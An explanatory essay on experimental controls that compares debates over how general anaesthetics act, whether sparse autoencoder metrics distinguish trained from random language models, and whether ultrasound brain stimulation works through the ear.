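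The evidence is weaker for inhaled anaesthetics. The review *Inhaled Anesthetics* reports that one form of isoflurane, and of several related drugs, acts more strongly on two types of receptor, but that the difference is smaller in living animals than in isolated preparations. Jepson and colleagues cite studies that found minimal differences in potency between the forms. Similar potencies remove one of the best arguments for a protein target, but they don't rule one out, because a large enough binding pocket could accept both forms.

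Longer alcohols are more soluble in oil and, as the lipid theory predicts, more potent, but beyond a certain length they stop working as anaesthetics. In *Mapping of general anaesthetic target sites provides a molecular basis for cutoff effects*, Franks and Lieb (1985) found a similar cutoff in luciferase and explained it by the limited size of the protein's pocket. In 1986 they tested alcohols on both sides of the cutoff and found that the longer ones still dissolved in lipid membranes, in the proportions expected from their length. This counts against a possible defence of the lipid theory, that the longest alcohols fail because they do not enter membranes well.

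Other compounds dissolve in fat but are weak anaesthetics or do not work at all. Koblin, Chortkoff and colleagues (1994), in *Polyhalogenated and perfluorinated compounds that disobey the Meyer-Overton hypothesis*, tested 14 compounds rich in fluorine or other halogens on rats. When a compound caused agitation or failed to anaesthetise by itself, they combined it with desflurane, a conventional anaesthetic, to see whether it contributed to anaesthesia. Only nine compounds had a measurable MAC. For these, MAC times λ ranged from 3.7 to 24.8 atmospheres, or about 2 to 14 times the usual value.

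Such a failure would be weak evidence if the compound never reached the brain. In *Pharmacokinetics Do Not Explain the Absence of an Anesthetic Effect of Perfluoropropane or Perfluoropentane*, Chortkoff, Laster and colleagues (1994) tested this for two gases that do not anaesthetise rats, and ruled it out.

These compounds show that solubility in oil is not sufficient for anaesthesia, but they do not rule out every lipid theory. Alcohols are more potent than their solubility in oil predicts, while the highly halogenated compounds are less potent. Both deviations suggest a site that is more polar than olive oil. The site could be a protein pocket or the outer part of the membrane, where the lipids meet water.

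Another objection to the lipid theory is that anaesthetics change membranes only slightly at clinical doses. Jepson and colleagues cite an early estimate that the membranes of red blood cells expand by about 0.4%. According to the review *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action*, most studies that found changes in membranes used concentrations far above clinical ones. A slight rise in body temperature changes a membrane's density and fluidity about as much as an anaesthetic does, without making people unconscious.

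The strongest evidence for a protein target came from genetically altered mice. The GABA-A receptor is a channel that lets chloride into a nerve cell when the signalling molecule GABA binds to it, which usually makes the cell less active. In 2003 Rachel Jurd, Uwe Rudolph and co-workers replaced a single amino acid in this receptor's β3 subunit. The injected anaesthetics etomidate and propofol no longer stopped the mutant mice from moving in response to a painful stimulus. The inhaled anaesthetics halothane and enflurane worked almost as well as in normal mice.

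The mutation did not change the membrane's lipids, so a theory based only on solubility cannot explain the resistance. The inhaled drugs served as a control, because a mutation that made the mice harder to anaesthetise in general should have weakened all four drugs. The result establishes a particular receptor as a major target of etomidate and propofol, but it also shows that this site cannot explain how inhaled anaesthetics stop movement.

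### A revived role for lipids

The mechanism of inhaled anaesthetics therefore remained open, and in 2020 Mahmud Arif Pavel, Scott Hansen and co-workers proposed one that involves both lipids and a protein. It starts with lipid rafts, small patches of membrane in which the lipids pack together in an orderly way. The proposed steps are:

1. The anaesthetic disrupts the rafts, which normally hold an enzyme called phospholipase D2 (PLD2).
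2. The freed enzyme produces phosphatidic acid close to a potassium channel called TREK-1.
3. Phosphatidic acid opens the channel, and potassium flows out of the cell.
4. The loss of positive charge makes the nerve cell less likely to fire.

This differs from the old theory because the lipids do not have to disturb every channel in the membrane. A small change in a few patches could have a large effect through the enzyme.

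Most of the evidence came from cells, but the team also reported that fruit flies without the enzyme resisted chloroform. *Turning to Drosophila for help in resolving general anesthesia*, a letter to the journal by van Swinderen and Hines, criticised the fly evidence. The behavioural result came from a single experiment with one drug, and the team reported no sample sizes or error bars. For the images of fly brains, the team ran a statistical test on more than 16,000 data points without stating how many flies they came from. Measurements from the same brain are not independent, so such a test can make a difference between a few animals look far more certain than it is.

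van Swinderen and Hines also proposed a control that bears on the whole mechanism. Researchers could compare an anaesthetic with a chemically similar compound that does not anaesthetise. If both disrupt the rafts, the disruption cannot be enough to cause anaesthesia.

Later work has supported parts of the pathway without settling whether it causes anaesthesia. *Mechanical activation of TWIK-related potassium channel by nanoscopic movement* reports that stretching a cell can also open TREK-1 through PLD2. The same study found that flies with less of the enzyme are hypersensitive to mechanical force. This may confound the chloroform experiment, since a fly that reacts more strongly to being jolted could appear resistant to an anaesthetic.

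Anaesthetics may also open the channel without help from lipids. In *Mechanistic insights into volatile anesthetic modulation of K2P channels*, Wague, Joseph and colleagues (2020) identified a site on TREK-1 itself where isoflurane binds.

Jepson and colleagues also defend a lipid mechanism, but doubt that rafts exist naturally in cell membranes. Their earlier images suggested that the labels used to make rafts visible may create them. They instead measured how fast individual fluorescent molecules diffuse within a membrane, using 100,000 to a million movements per measurement. In artificial membranes, at nominal concentrations near the anaesthetic dose, chloroform increased the diffusion rate by 5%, and halothane and diethyl ether increased it by about 4%. The effect disappeared when the team washed out chloroform. In cultured cells, chloroform at the same nominal dose increased the rate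 by about 8%.

The similar increases for the three drugs are weaker evidence than they appear, because at equally potent doses similar amounts of each drug dissolve in the membrane, and almost any property that depends on that amount will change by a similar degree. This is the Meyer-Overton correlation again, and the luciferase results showed that it cannot identify the site of action. The old objection about temperature also still applies. If diffusion rises by about 3% per degree, which is typical for a fluid membrane, warming by less than two degrees would also produce a 5% increase.

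F6, a halogenated compound that does not anaesthetise, gave a more informative result. It did not substantially change diffusion, as one would expect if diffusion matters for anaesthesia. But it dissolves poorly in water, so the comparison is convincing only if enough F6 entered the membrane.

Jepson and colleagues propose that looser membranes let more chloride through, which would make nerve cells harder to excite. They filled tiny lipid spheres with a dye that dims on contact with chloride and placed them in a chloride solution. After 1,400 seconds, the dye retained 86% of its brightness without chloroform, about 75% with 1 millimole per litre and 58% with 8. The 1-millimole concentration is close to the clinical one, so the leak does not occur only at extreme concentrations. However, the team has yet to show that the leak is large enough to quiet a living nerve cell. The non-anaesthetic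 control for the leak was the solvent DMSO, which dissolves more readily in water than in oil. F6 would be a better control if its concentration inside the membrane were shown to match chloroform's.

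## Sparse autoencoders tested against random networks and random features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations into features, many of which people can recognise and name. Researchers often took good scores for these features as evidence that they had found the units a model computes with. Two teams later tested that inference, much as experiments with luciferase had tested the lipid theory. One team trained SAEs on networks with random weights, while the other used a trained network but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. In both cases, several of the usual scores stayed close to those of an ordinary SAE.

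### What the training rewards

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder holds the features' directions. For an activation h, the strength of feature i is typically

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned vector and bᵢ a learned offset. Leaving aside a constant, the sum of the directions weighted by these strengths is the rebuilt activation, ĥ. Training minimises

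‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This would explain why one neuron in the small transformer studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular, and features in those directions interfere little as long as few are active at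 once.

The SAE training objective does not reward finding the features that the model uses. Suppose a model represents "red" and "car" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An SAE can reconstruct the activation for "red car" exactly from two features with a total strength of 2, or from a single feature halfway between them with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty grows with total strength, so the objective favors the single feature.

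Bricken and colleagues looked for one simple number that would show whether an SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers have since relied mainly on four measures:

1. **Reconstruction.** The explained variance is 1 minus the average squared error, divided by the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average activation.
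2. **Automated interpretability.** A language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the score measures how well it does.
3. **Sparse probing.** Researchers pick the feature whose strength differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and train a probe on that feature alone.
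4. **Causal editing.** In a test called RAVEL, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves French as its language. The score averages the success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers in both neuroscience and AI have tested their methods on cases where those methods should find nothing. The best-known example is the 2009 scan of a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a similar 2018 result by Julius Adebayo and co-workers on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a network's output. They found that these maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights.

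Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several alternatives:

- the same model before any training,
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one version with the original token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token on entry) and in another without them,
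- a control with the trained weights, in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it occurred.

The team trained SAEs on layers throughout each network and drew 100 features at random from each. Another language model with 70 billion parameters wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar between the two. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower on interpretability, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models where the team tried it.

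The control is informative because it failed despite having all the trained weights. It lacked the consistent set of numbers for each token that the random networks had. The scores therefore depended heavily on the form in which text entered the network.

Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show how a random network could preserve this structure. Suppose the input is already a sparse mixture of features, h = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix W produces

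Wh = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths z are the same, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers are not linear, but when Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP, the output still looked sparse. Unstructured noise came out looking nearly as sparse, so the network may create some of the apparent structure itself. The team leaves open whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more in transformers.

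A random transformer is a less complete control than luciferase, which contained no lipid, because it still carries information about its input text. An SAE feature that responds to the word "trainers" in a random network reflects a real property of the text, but not one the network learned.

### What the average score hides

Heap and colleagues show three features from the largest model before it was trained, which respond to "trainers", "papers" and "Fest". In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter argued that such single-token features explain the similar scores, because a feature that responds to one word is the easiest kind to describe and predict.

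Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. H is zero for a feature that responds to one token only, and log 8 ≈ 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it tended to stay low, and the features with higher entropy usually had worse interpretability scores. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and high scores, which means that they responded to many different words in a way that a description could capture.

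High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Features that combine high entropy with a good description distinguish the trained network, and averaging over features hides this difference.

The sample also shows how poor an automated description can be. One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the automated description was that it responded to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

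*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that, among 3.5 million features in five trained models, those that respond to a single word and its variants were concentrated in the first layer. An SAE that finds mostly such features deep in a network should therefore arouse suspicion, even if the features score well.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether training an SAE finds the right features. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew.

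Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of features and sparsity, and came in four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges features in a hierarchy.

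When all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

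The low percentages are partly a consequence of how rare most of the features were. With this distribution, the commonest fraction f of features accounts for about

1 − 10^(−4.3f)

of all feature activity. The commonest 8% account for 55% of it, and the commonest 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss more than nine-tenths of the features and still capture much of what happens in a typical activation. That is little comfort to a researcher looking for a rare feature. The more serious problem is that explained variance was nearly the same for all four designs, so it gave no hint that one had found about five times as many features as the others.

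Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations between features. The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on the sparsity setting, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

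The team argues that features must be harder to recover from real activations, where they are correlated. This isn't certain, because the artificial data are unusually crowded. They have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs the team trained on a real model typically used 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. The experiment shows that SAEs can reconstruct data well while recovering its features poorly, but not how many features they miss in practice.

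### Random features in a trained network

For the test on real activations, the team used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
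- **Frozen encoder:** the vectors that determine when each feature is active stay random, while the thresholds and the directions learn.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions had barely moved from their initial values.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features in the middle layer, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing.

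| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. No single baseline came close on every measure. The frozen decoder did well on probing but poorly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

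The word "match" also overstates the statistical results. Each measure had 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that no difference exists.

An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it preserves all the other facts but fails to alter the chosen one. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. We can learn little from the baselines' similar scores there, because no version edited facts well.

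The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.73 in the middle layer is harder to dismiss, because this version edited facts as well as one that had learned freely, even though its directions stayed fairly close to random. TopK, the best design on artificial data, followed the same general pattern, and its frozen versions also stayed competitive on Gemma.

### How much the frozen versions still learn

One reply to these results is that the baselines are far from random, because training still adjusts at least half of each SAE and the activations all come from a trained network. A random encoder vector responds to activations that lie near one another, and a trained model may well give related texts nearby activations. This could explain why about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

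The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. If d₀ is a feature's random starting direction, the constraint allows it to become

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That is the chance of being able to reach the feature exactly. A direction can still move until its similarity to almost any chosen feature is about 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

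Partial alignment may not fully explain these results, though. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the highest similarity a direction could reach in this way to about 0.3, but the editing score dropped only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Explained variance fell more, from 0.79 to 0.69.

The number of features may help explain the probing scores. Sparse probing searches the whole set for the feature that best tracks a concept, and as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of the more than 70,000 candidates will track it moderately well by chance. A similar search through random directions is therefore a fairer comparison than guessing.

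If an SAE scores equally well on a random network, its score does not depend on what the model learned, whereas an equal score from a frozen SAE on a trained network means the score does not depend on the SAE having learned all of its parts. A real feature of the model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Measurements that do separate trained from random

Some tests distinguish trained networks from random ones quite well. Bricken and colleagues ran the random-weights control on their one-layer transformer in 2023, and Heap and colleagues say that automated interpretability scores effectively separated the trained network from the random one. According to a passage quoted in the online discussion, the random network produced many single-token features, and Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of the rest.

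Games offer a stricter test because researchers can list in advance what a good SAE should find. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. They looked for features that indicated a particular fact, such as a knight on f3, with at least 95% precision, then tried to rebuild the whole board from the active ones. According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights.

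Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language, where a concept is often rare and has its own word. But this difference also makes the test useful, because a list of moves does not state where the pieces stand. A network has to compute the position, whereas a feature for the word "security" needs no computation.

Another approach examines the connections between features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. For each pair of active features they calculated the derivative

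Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j),

which measures how much a small change in one affects the other. With 32 active features on each side, an input has 1,024 possible connections. If most are close to zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features, which makes the computation easier to follow.

The connections were sparser in trained Pythia models than in random ones. The difference was modest for ordinary SAEs but much larger when the team added a penalty on connections to the training objective, because the penalty increased sparsity far more in the trained networks. Three of the four researchers also worked on the random-network study, so largely the same group produced the negative result and one of the best replies to it. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary. It indicates that training created structure that SAEs can detect, but does not show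 that people have named the features correctly.

Probes can also distinguish trained networks from random ones, if the baseline is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether probes could identify parts of speech in BERT. Only the middle layers did significantly better than 100 random networks, though all layers might look impressive compared with a simple guess.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

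*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* introduces its argument with another experiment on BERT. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence, and measured how strongly the main axes of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. This is expected, because 600 independent tests, for example, would produce about 30 such results by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests removes these false positives, as it did for the salmon. However, a probe on the same network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and that kind of correction doesn't address this result.

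The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure that researchers tend to group together:

1. **Estimation error.** The result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or arises from running many tests without correction.
2. **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network poorly.
3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
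4. **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** Researchers measure one thing, such as whether a probe can read a concept, and claim another, such as that the network computes it.

SAEs are open to all four problems. Features that do not recur in a second training run could reflect estimation error or non-identifiability. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between directions from different runs was within 1.5% of the value for random directions. An activation that no sparse sum can rebuild would be a case of misspecification. The similar scores for trained and random networks mainly reveal a mismatch, because researchers had used the scores as evidence of learned computation, but the scores measure how easy features are to describe.

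Comparison with a random network addresses much of the fourth failure but little of the third, which is why the paper calls it a low bar. The paper gives the example of a system in which two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. One explanation uses only A and another uses only B. Both predict the output perfectly and could easily beat a random network. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because they are equally simple. Showing that both components matter requires an intervention. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based on B alone cannot predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based on A alone.

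### What the results establish about SAEs

The best-supported conclusion is that high average scores for reconstruction and automated interpretability do not show that an SAE has found features the model learned. Probing scores are similarly weak evidence unless they clearly exceed those of a frozen baseline. The two main studies reached this conclusion using different null models, SAE designs and language models, although none of the language models had more than 8 billion parameters.

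Fully trained SAEs usually beat the frozen ones, though often by little, and the tests based on entropy, chess positions and connections all found differences between trained and random networks. These results contradict the broader claim that SAEs find only artefacts. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its present title limits the claim to the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

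Of the four measures, causal editing has the least settled result. It is the only one that intervenes on the model, so one would expect nearly random directions to do worst on it. The soft-frozen decoder matched ordinary SAEs in one layer of one model, but in the other two settings no SAE edited well enough for a useful comparison. Repeating the test where ordinary SAEs edit successfully would show whether the match is general.

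An average across features neither supports nor refutes a claim about an individual feature. To show that a model uses a particular feature, a researcher still has to intervene on that feature, with matched random controls. The newer tests also need further checks. Farnik and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones but did not try frozen SAEs, so it remains unclear how much of the sparse connectivity depends on the SAE having learned the right directions.

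## Ultrasound stimulation of the brain and the ear

An intervention can produce its effect in an unintended way. Transcranial ultrasound stimulation focuses sound, at frequencies far above human hearing, through the skull onto a small part of the brain. Early rodent experiments seemed to show that it makes neurons at the focus fire. In 2018 two teams found that the animals' ears respond to the stimulation, which could explain much of the brain activity and movement that followed. Researchers have since found effects that do not depend on hearing, although in mice these effects involve far fewer neurons than the early responses suggested.

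### Movement from a focused beam

*Transcranial pulsed ultrasound stimulates intact brain circuits* (2010) reported that ultrasound aimed at a mouse's motor cortex activated neurons there and made the animal move. The method had a lateral resolution of about 2 mm, much finer than magnetic stimulation's, and required no surgery or genetic changes.

The experiments controlled for heat and for false signals from the equipment. Brain temperature rose by less than 0.01 °C, so heat was probably not responsible. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops nerve cells from firing, suppressed the activity, so the signal came from neurons. But a noise can also make neurons fire and startle a mouse into moving, and neither control could show whether the ultrasound acted on the brain directly or the mouse heard it.

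### Disabling the ear

Hongsun Guo, Hubert Lim and co-workers used electrodes to record how the brains of guinea pigs respond to ultrasound. *Tuning the Brain* (Cipriano, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found extensive activity in the primary auditory cortex and in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The activity appeared at many ultrasound settings, even with single pulses. It disappeared when the team either cut both auditory nerves or removed the fluid from both cochleas, the parts of the inner ear that turn vibration into nerve signals.

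The second team filmed most of the cortex at once in mice whose neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, a sign of firing. *Ultrasonic Neuromodulation Causes Widespread Cortical Activation via an Indirect Auditory Mechanism* (Sato, Shapiro and Tsao, 2018) reports that ultrasound produced a pattern of activity like the one for audible sound and unlike the one for flashes of light. The auditory cortex responded first and at the lowest intensities, wherever the team aimed the beam.

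Ultrasound and audible sound also produced similar movements, consistent with a startle reflex. Drugs that damage hearing weakened the movements in both cases, but the mice still reacted normally to puffs of air, so the drugs had not simply made them sluggish. Only the guinea-pig experiment showed that the cortical activity depends on the ear, although researchers often cite the two studies together. Cipriano and colleagues point out that the mouse study has no cortical recordings from deaf animals because too many of the older mice used for imaging died after chemical deafening.

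Another of its controls could easily have been mistaken for good evidence of direct stimulation. The movements stopped when the team broke the contact between the ultrasound source and the head. This rules out noise travelling through the air as the cause, but breaking contact removes both the beam from the brain and the vibration from the skull, so the control can't distinguish between their effects.

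### Why the pulses are audible

Ultrasound pushes steadily on any material that absorbs or reflects it. Write the pressure of the wave as

p(t) = A(t) sin(2πft),

where f is the ultrasound frequency and A(t) is the wave's strength, which changes much more slowly. The push is proportional to the average of p² over one oscillation, or

A(t)² / 2.

The force on bone and tissue does not depend on the frequency f, so it follows only the rise and fall of the pulses. A common protocol for humans uses 500 kHz ultrasound in pulses of 0.3 milliseconds (ms), repeated 1,000 times a second. The 150 oscillations in each pulse are far too fast to hear, but the pulses push on the head 1,000 times a second, which corresponds to a 1 kHz tone. A single long pulse can be audible too, because a sudden start or stop contains a wide range of frequencies, like a click.

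In *Transcranial ultrasound stimulation in humans is associated with an auditory confound*, 18 people received ultrasound to the visual cortex. They reported hearing a tone that let them tell real stimulation from none, and their brain waves resembled a response to sound. Playing a similar sound through earphones removed both this brain response and their ability to tell the difference. Measurements on a skull confirmed that it conducts sound at the frequency of the ultrasound pulses.

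Researchers do not know exactly how the vibration reaches the cochlea. *Ultrasound neuromodulation depends on pulse repetition frequency* mentions two hypotheses, sideways waves in the bone and transmission through the cochlear fluid. It also notes that people reported hearing ultrasound as early as 1950. Once the cochlea responds, connections from the auditory system can activate other parts of the cortex. Guo's team explained activity outside the auditory cortex this way, according to *Low-Intensity Ultrasound Causes Direct Excitation of Auditory Cortical Neurons*.

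### Deaf mice and isolated neurons

In 2019 Morteza Mohammadjavadi and co-workers reported that two strains of genetically deaf mice moved in response to ultrasound just as hearing mice did. They also gave hearing mice pulses that rose and fell smoothly instead of abruptly. Cipriano and colleagues describe how this abolished the brainstem's response to sound but left the movements intact. The mice therefore did not need to hear the ultrasound to move in these experiments, though it might still have acted through another sense, such as touch.

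Researchers from both 2018 teams then worked together on a better test. In *Effects of focused ultrasound in a “clean” mouse model of ultrasonic neuromodulation*, Guo, Salahshoor and colleagues (2023) bred mice that hear normally until an injection of diphtheria toxin destroys the sensory cells of the inner ear. The mice also carry the glowing calcium protein, so the team could film the cortex of awake, deaf mice. These mice still responded normally to light.

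In hearing mice, ultrasound at 916 kHz activated much of the cortex at a pressure of only 100 kilopascals (kPa). Deaf mice showed no such widespread response at pressures up to 900 kPa, and the team found no direct response at the ultrasound's focus either. Some of the pulse patterns came from earlier studies that had reported local activity, but they produced no visible response in deaf mice even at three to four times the pressures used in those studies.

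Some side effects remained in deaf animals. At 270 kHz, where the focus is nearly 9 mm wide, a pressure of 900 kPa activated both sides of the brain about equally, perhaps through touch receptors. Above 1,600 kPa, a very strong signal began at the focus and spread across one hemisphere, but tissue examined after stimulation at 2,000 kPa showed damage in two of three animals. So even a response that starts at the focus may not show how ultrasound affects healthy neurons.

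Neurons outside the body respond directly to ultrasound. Guo and colleagues used settings that excite cultured neurons, which have no connection to an ear. Cipriano and colleagues report that ultrasound opens channels sensitive to mechanical force in such cells, and that the resulting current opens other channels that amplify the signal. *Ultrasound neuromodulation depends on pulse repetition frequency* reports direct effects in slices of mouse brain and suggests that Sato and colleagues' camera failed to detect a weak direct response in living animals.

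This is plausible, because a camera that films the whole cortex averages over many cells, and heat makes the calcium protein dimmer. Guo and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.85% per degree. Suppose that 1% of neurons brightened by 50%. The average would rise by 0.5%, and a warming of

0.5 / 0.85 ≈ 0.6 °C

would cancel it. (The response is illustrative.)

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Modulation of Visual Circuits in Mice Independent of Auditory Confound*, looked at single cells instead. They surgically deafened seven mice, confirmed that the brainstem no longer responded to sound, and used a microscope to follow 3,018 neurons in the visual cortex. They classed a neuron as sensitive to ultrasound if it responded in more than 30% of trials. At 450 kPa, 1.14% of neurons (roughly 35) qualified, compared with 0.10% (roughly 3) when the ultrasound was off. The average signal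 across the field did not differ significantly, which helps explain why the earlier imaging found nothing.

The result is good evidence that ultrasound has an effect that does not depend on the ear. It is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that ultrasound acted directly on those particular neurons. The team averaged its images down to three frames a second and counted any response within three seconds, which is ample time for one neuron to excite another. The share of neurons that responded also did not rise steadily with pressure. It was higher at 69 kPa (0.45%) than at 178 kPa (0.17%), and only at the highest pressure did it differ significantly from the share without ultrasound.

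### A robust human effect that sound could reproduce

One of the most consistent findings in humans was that ultrasound over the hand area of the motor cortex makes it less excitable. Researchers test this with a magnetic pulse that makes a hand muscle twitch. The twitch is smaller if half a second of ultrasound precedes the pulse. For the sham condition in earlier studies, researchers flipped the ultrasound source over so that it no longer sent ultrasound into the head. Flipping the source, like breaking contact in the mouse experiment, also removes sound conducted through the skull.

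Kop, Shamli Oghli and colleagues (2024), in *Auditory confounds can drive online effects of transcranial ultrasonic stimulation in humans*, ran four experiments at three institutions with better controls. The largest had 27 participants. On a square-root scale, the twitch shrank by 0.18 with ultrasound on the hand area. It shrank by 0.22 when the team aimed at the face area on the other side of the brain, and by 0.22 when they played only a matching sound. If the effects of sound and direct stimulation simply add, the direct effect on the twitch is

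−0.18 − (−0.22) = +0.04,

which is slightly in the wrong direction. The differences between conditions were not significant.

The details also fit an explanation based on sound. In another experiment, 500 ms of stimulation reduced the twitch more than 100 ms did, whether or not the sound came with ultrasound. In the largest experiment, the reduction developed over the first 20 trials and then levelled off. A startle response should fade as people get used to the noise, so Kop and colleagues suggest that participants instead learned to use the sound as a cue that the magnetic pulse was coming.

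The study explains why this protocol suppresses the twitch, but it does not rule out that ultrasound can affect the motor cortex. The total dose was low compared with repetitive protocols. An exploratory analysis found that ultrasound changed how strongly one twitch predicted the next, depending on target and intensity, but only when a masking sound was playing.

### Three controls for a side route

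When researchers intervene on a target and see an effect, they learn that the intervention caused the effect, but not that the target carried it. The ultrasound had caused the movements and the smaller twitches all along. The mistake was to assume that it did so through the neurons at the focus. (Patching a network's activations can open side routes too.) The dispute produced three controls, which answer different questions:

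1. **Block the side route.** Researchers deafen an animal or mask the sound. If the effect survives, it does not need hearing, but it may still depend on touch or heat. If it disappears, they must check that the procedure has not harmed the animal in other ways, as the tests with air puffs and light did.
2. **Deliver the side effect alone.** Researchers play the sound without the ultrasound. If this reproduces the whole effect, sound is sufficient to explain it. The control requires them to know what the side effect is and to imitate it well.
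3. **Move the target and keep the side effect.** Researchers aim the same ultrasound at another part of the brain. If the result stays the same, it gives no evidence that the original target matters. This can expose a side effect that nobody has identified, provided it is equally strong at both sites. Sound conducted through bone may not be, which is why Kop and colleagues also tested both sites with masking.

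### Direct effects and current practice

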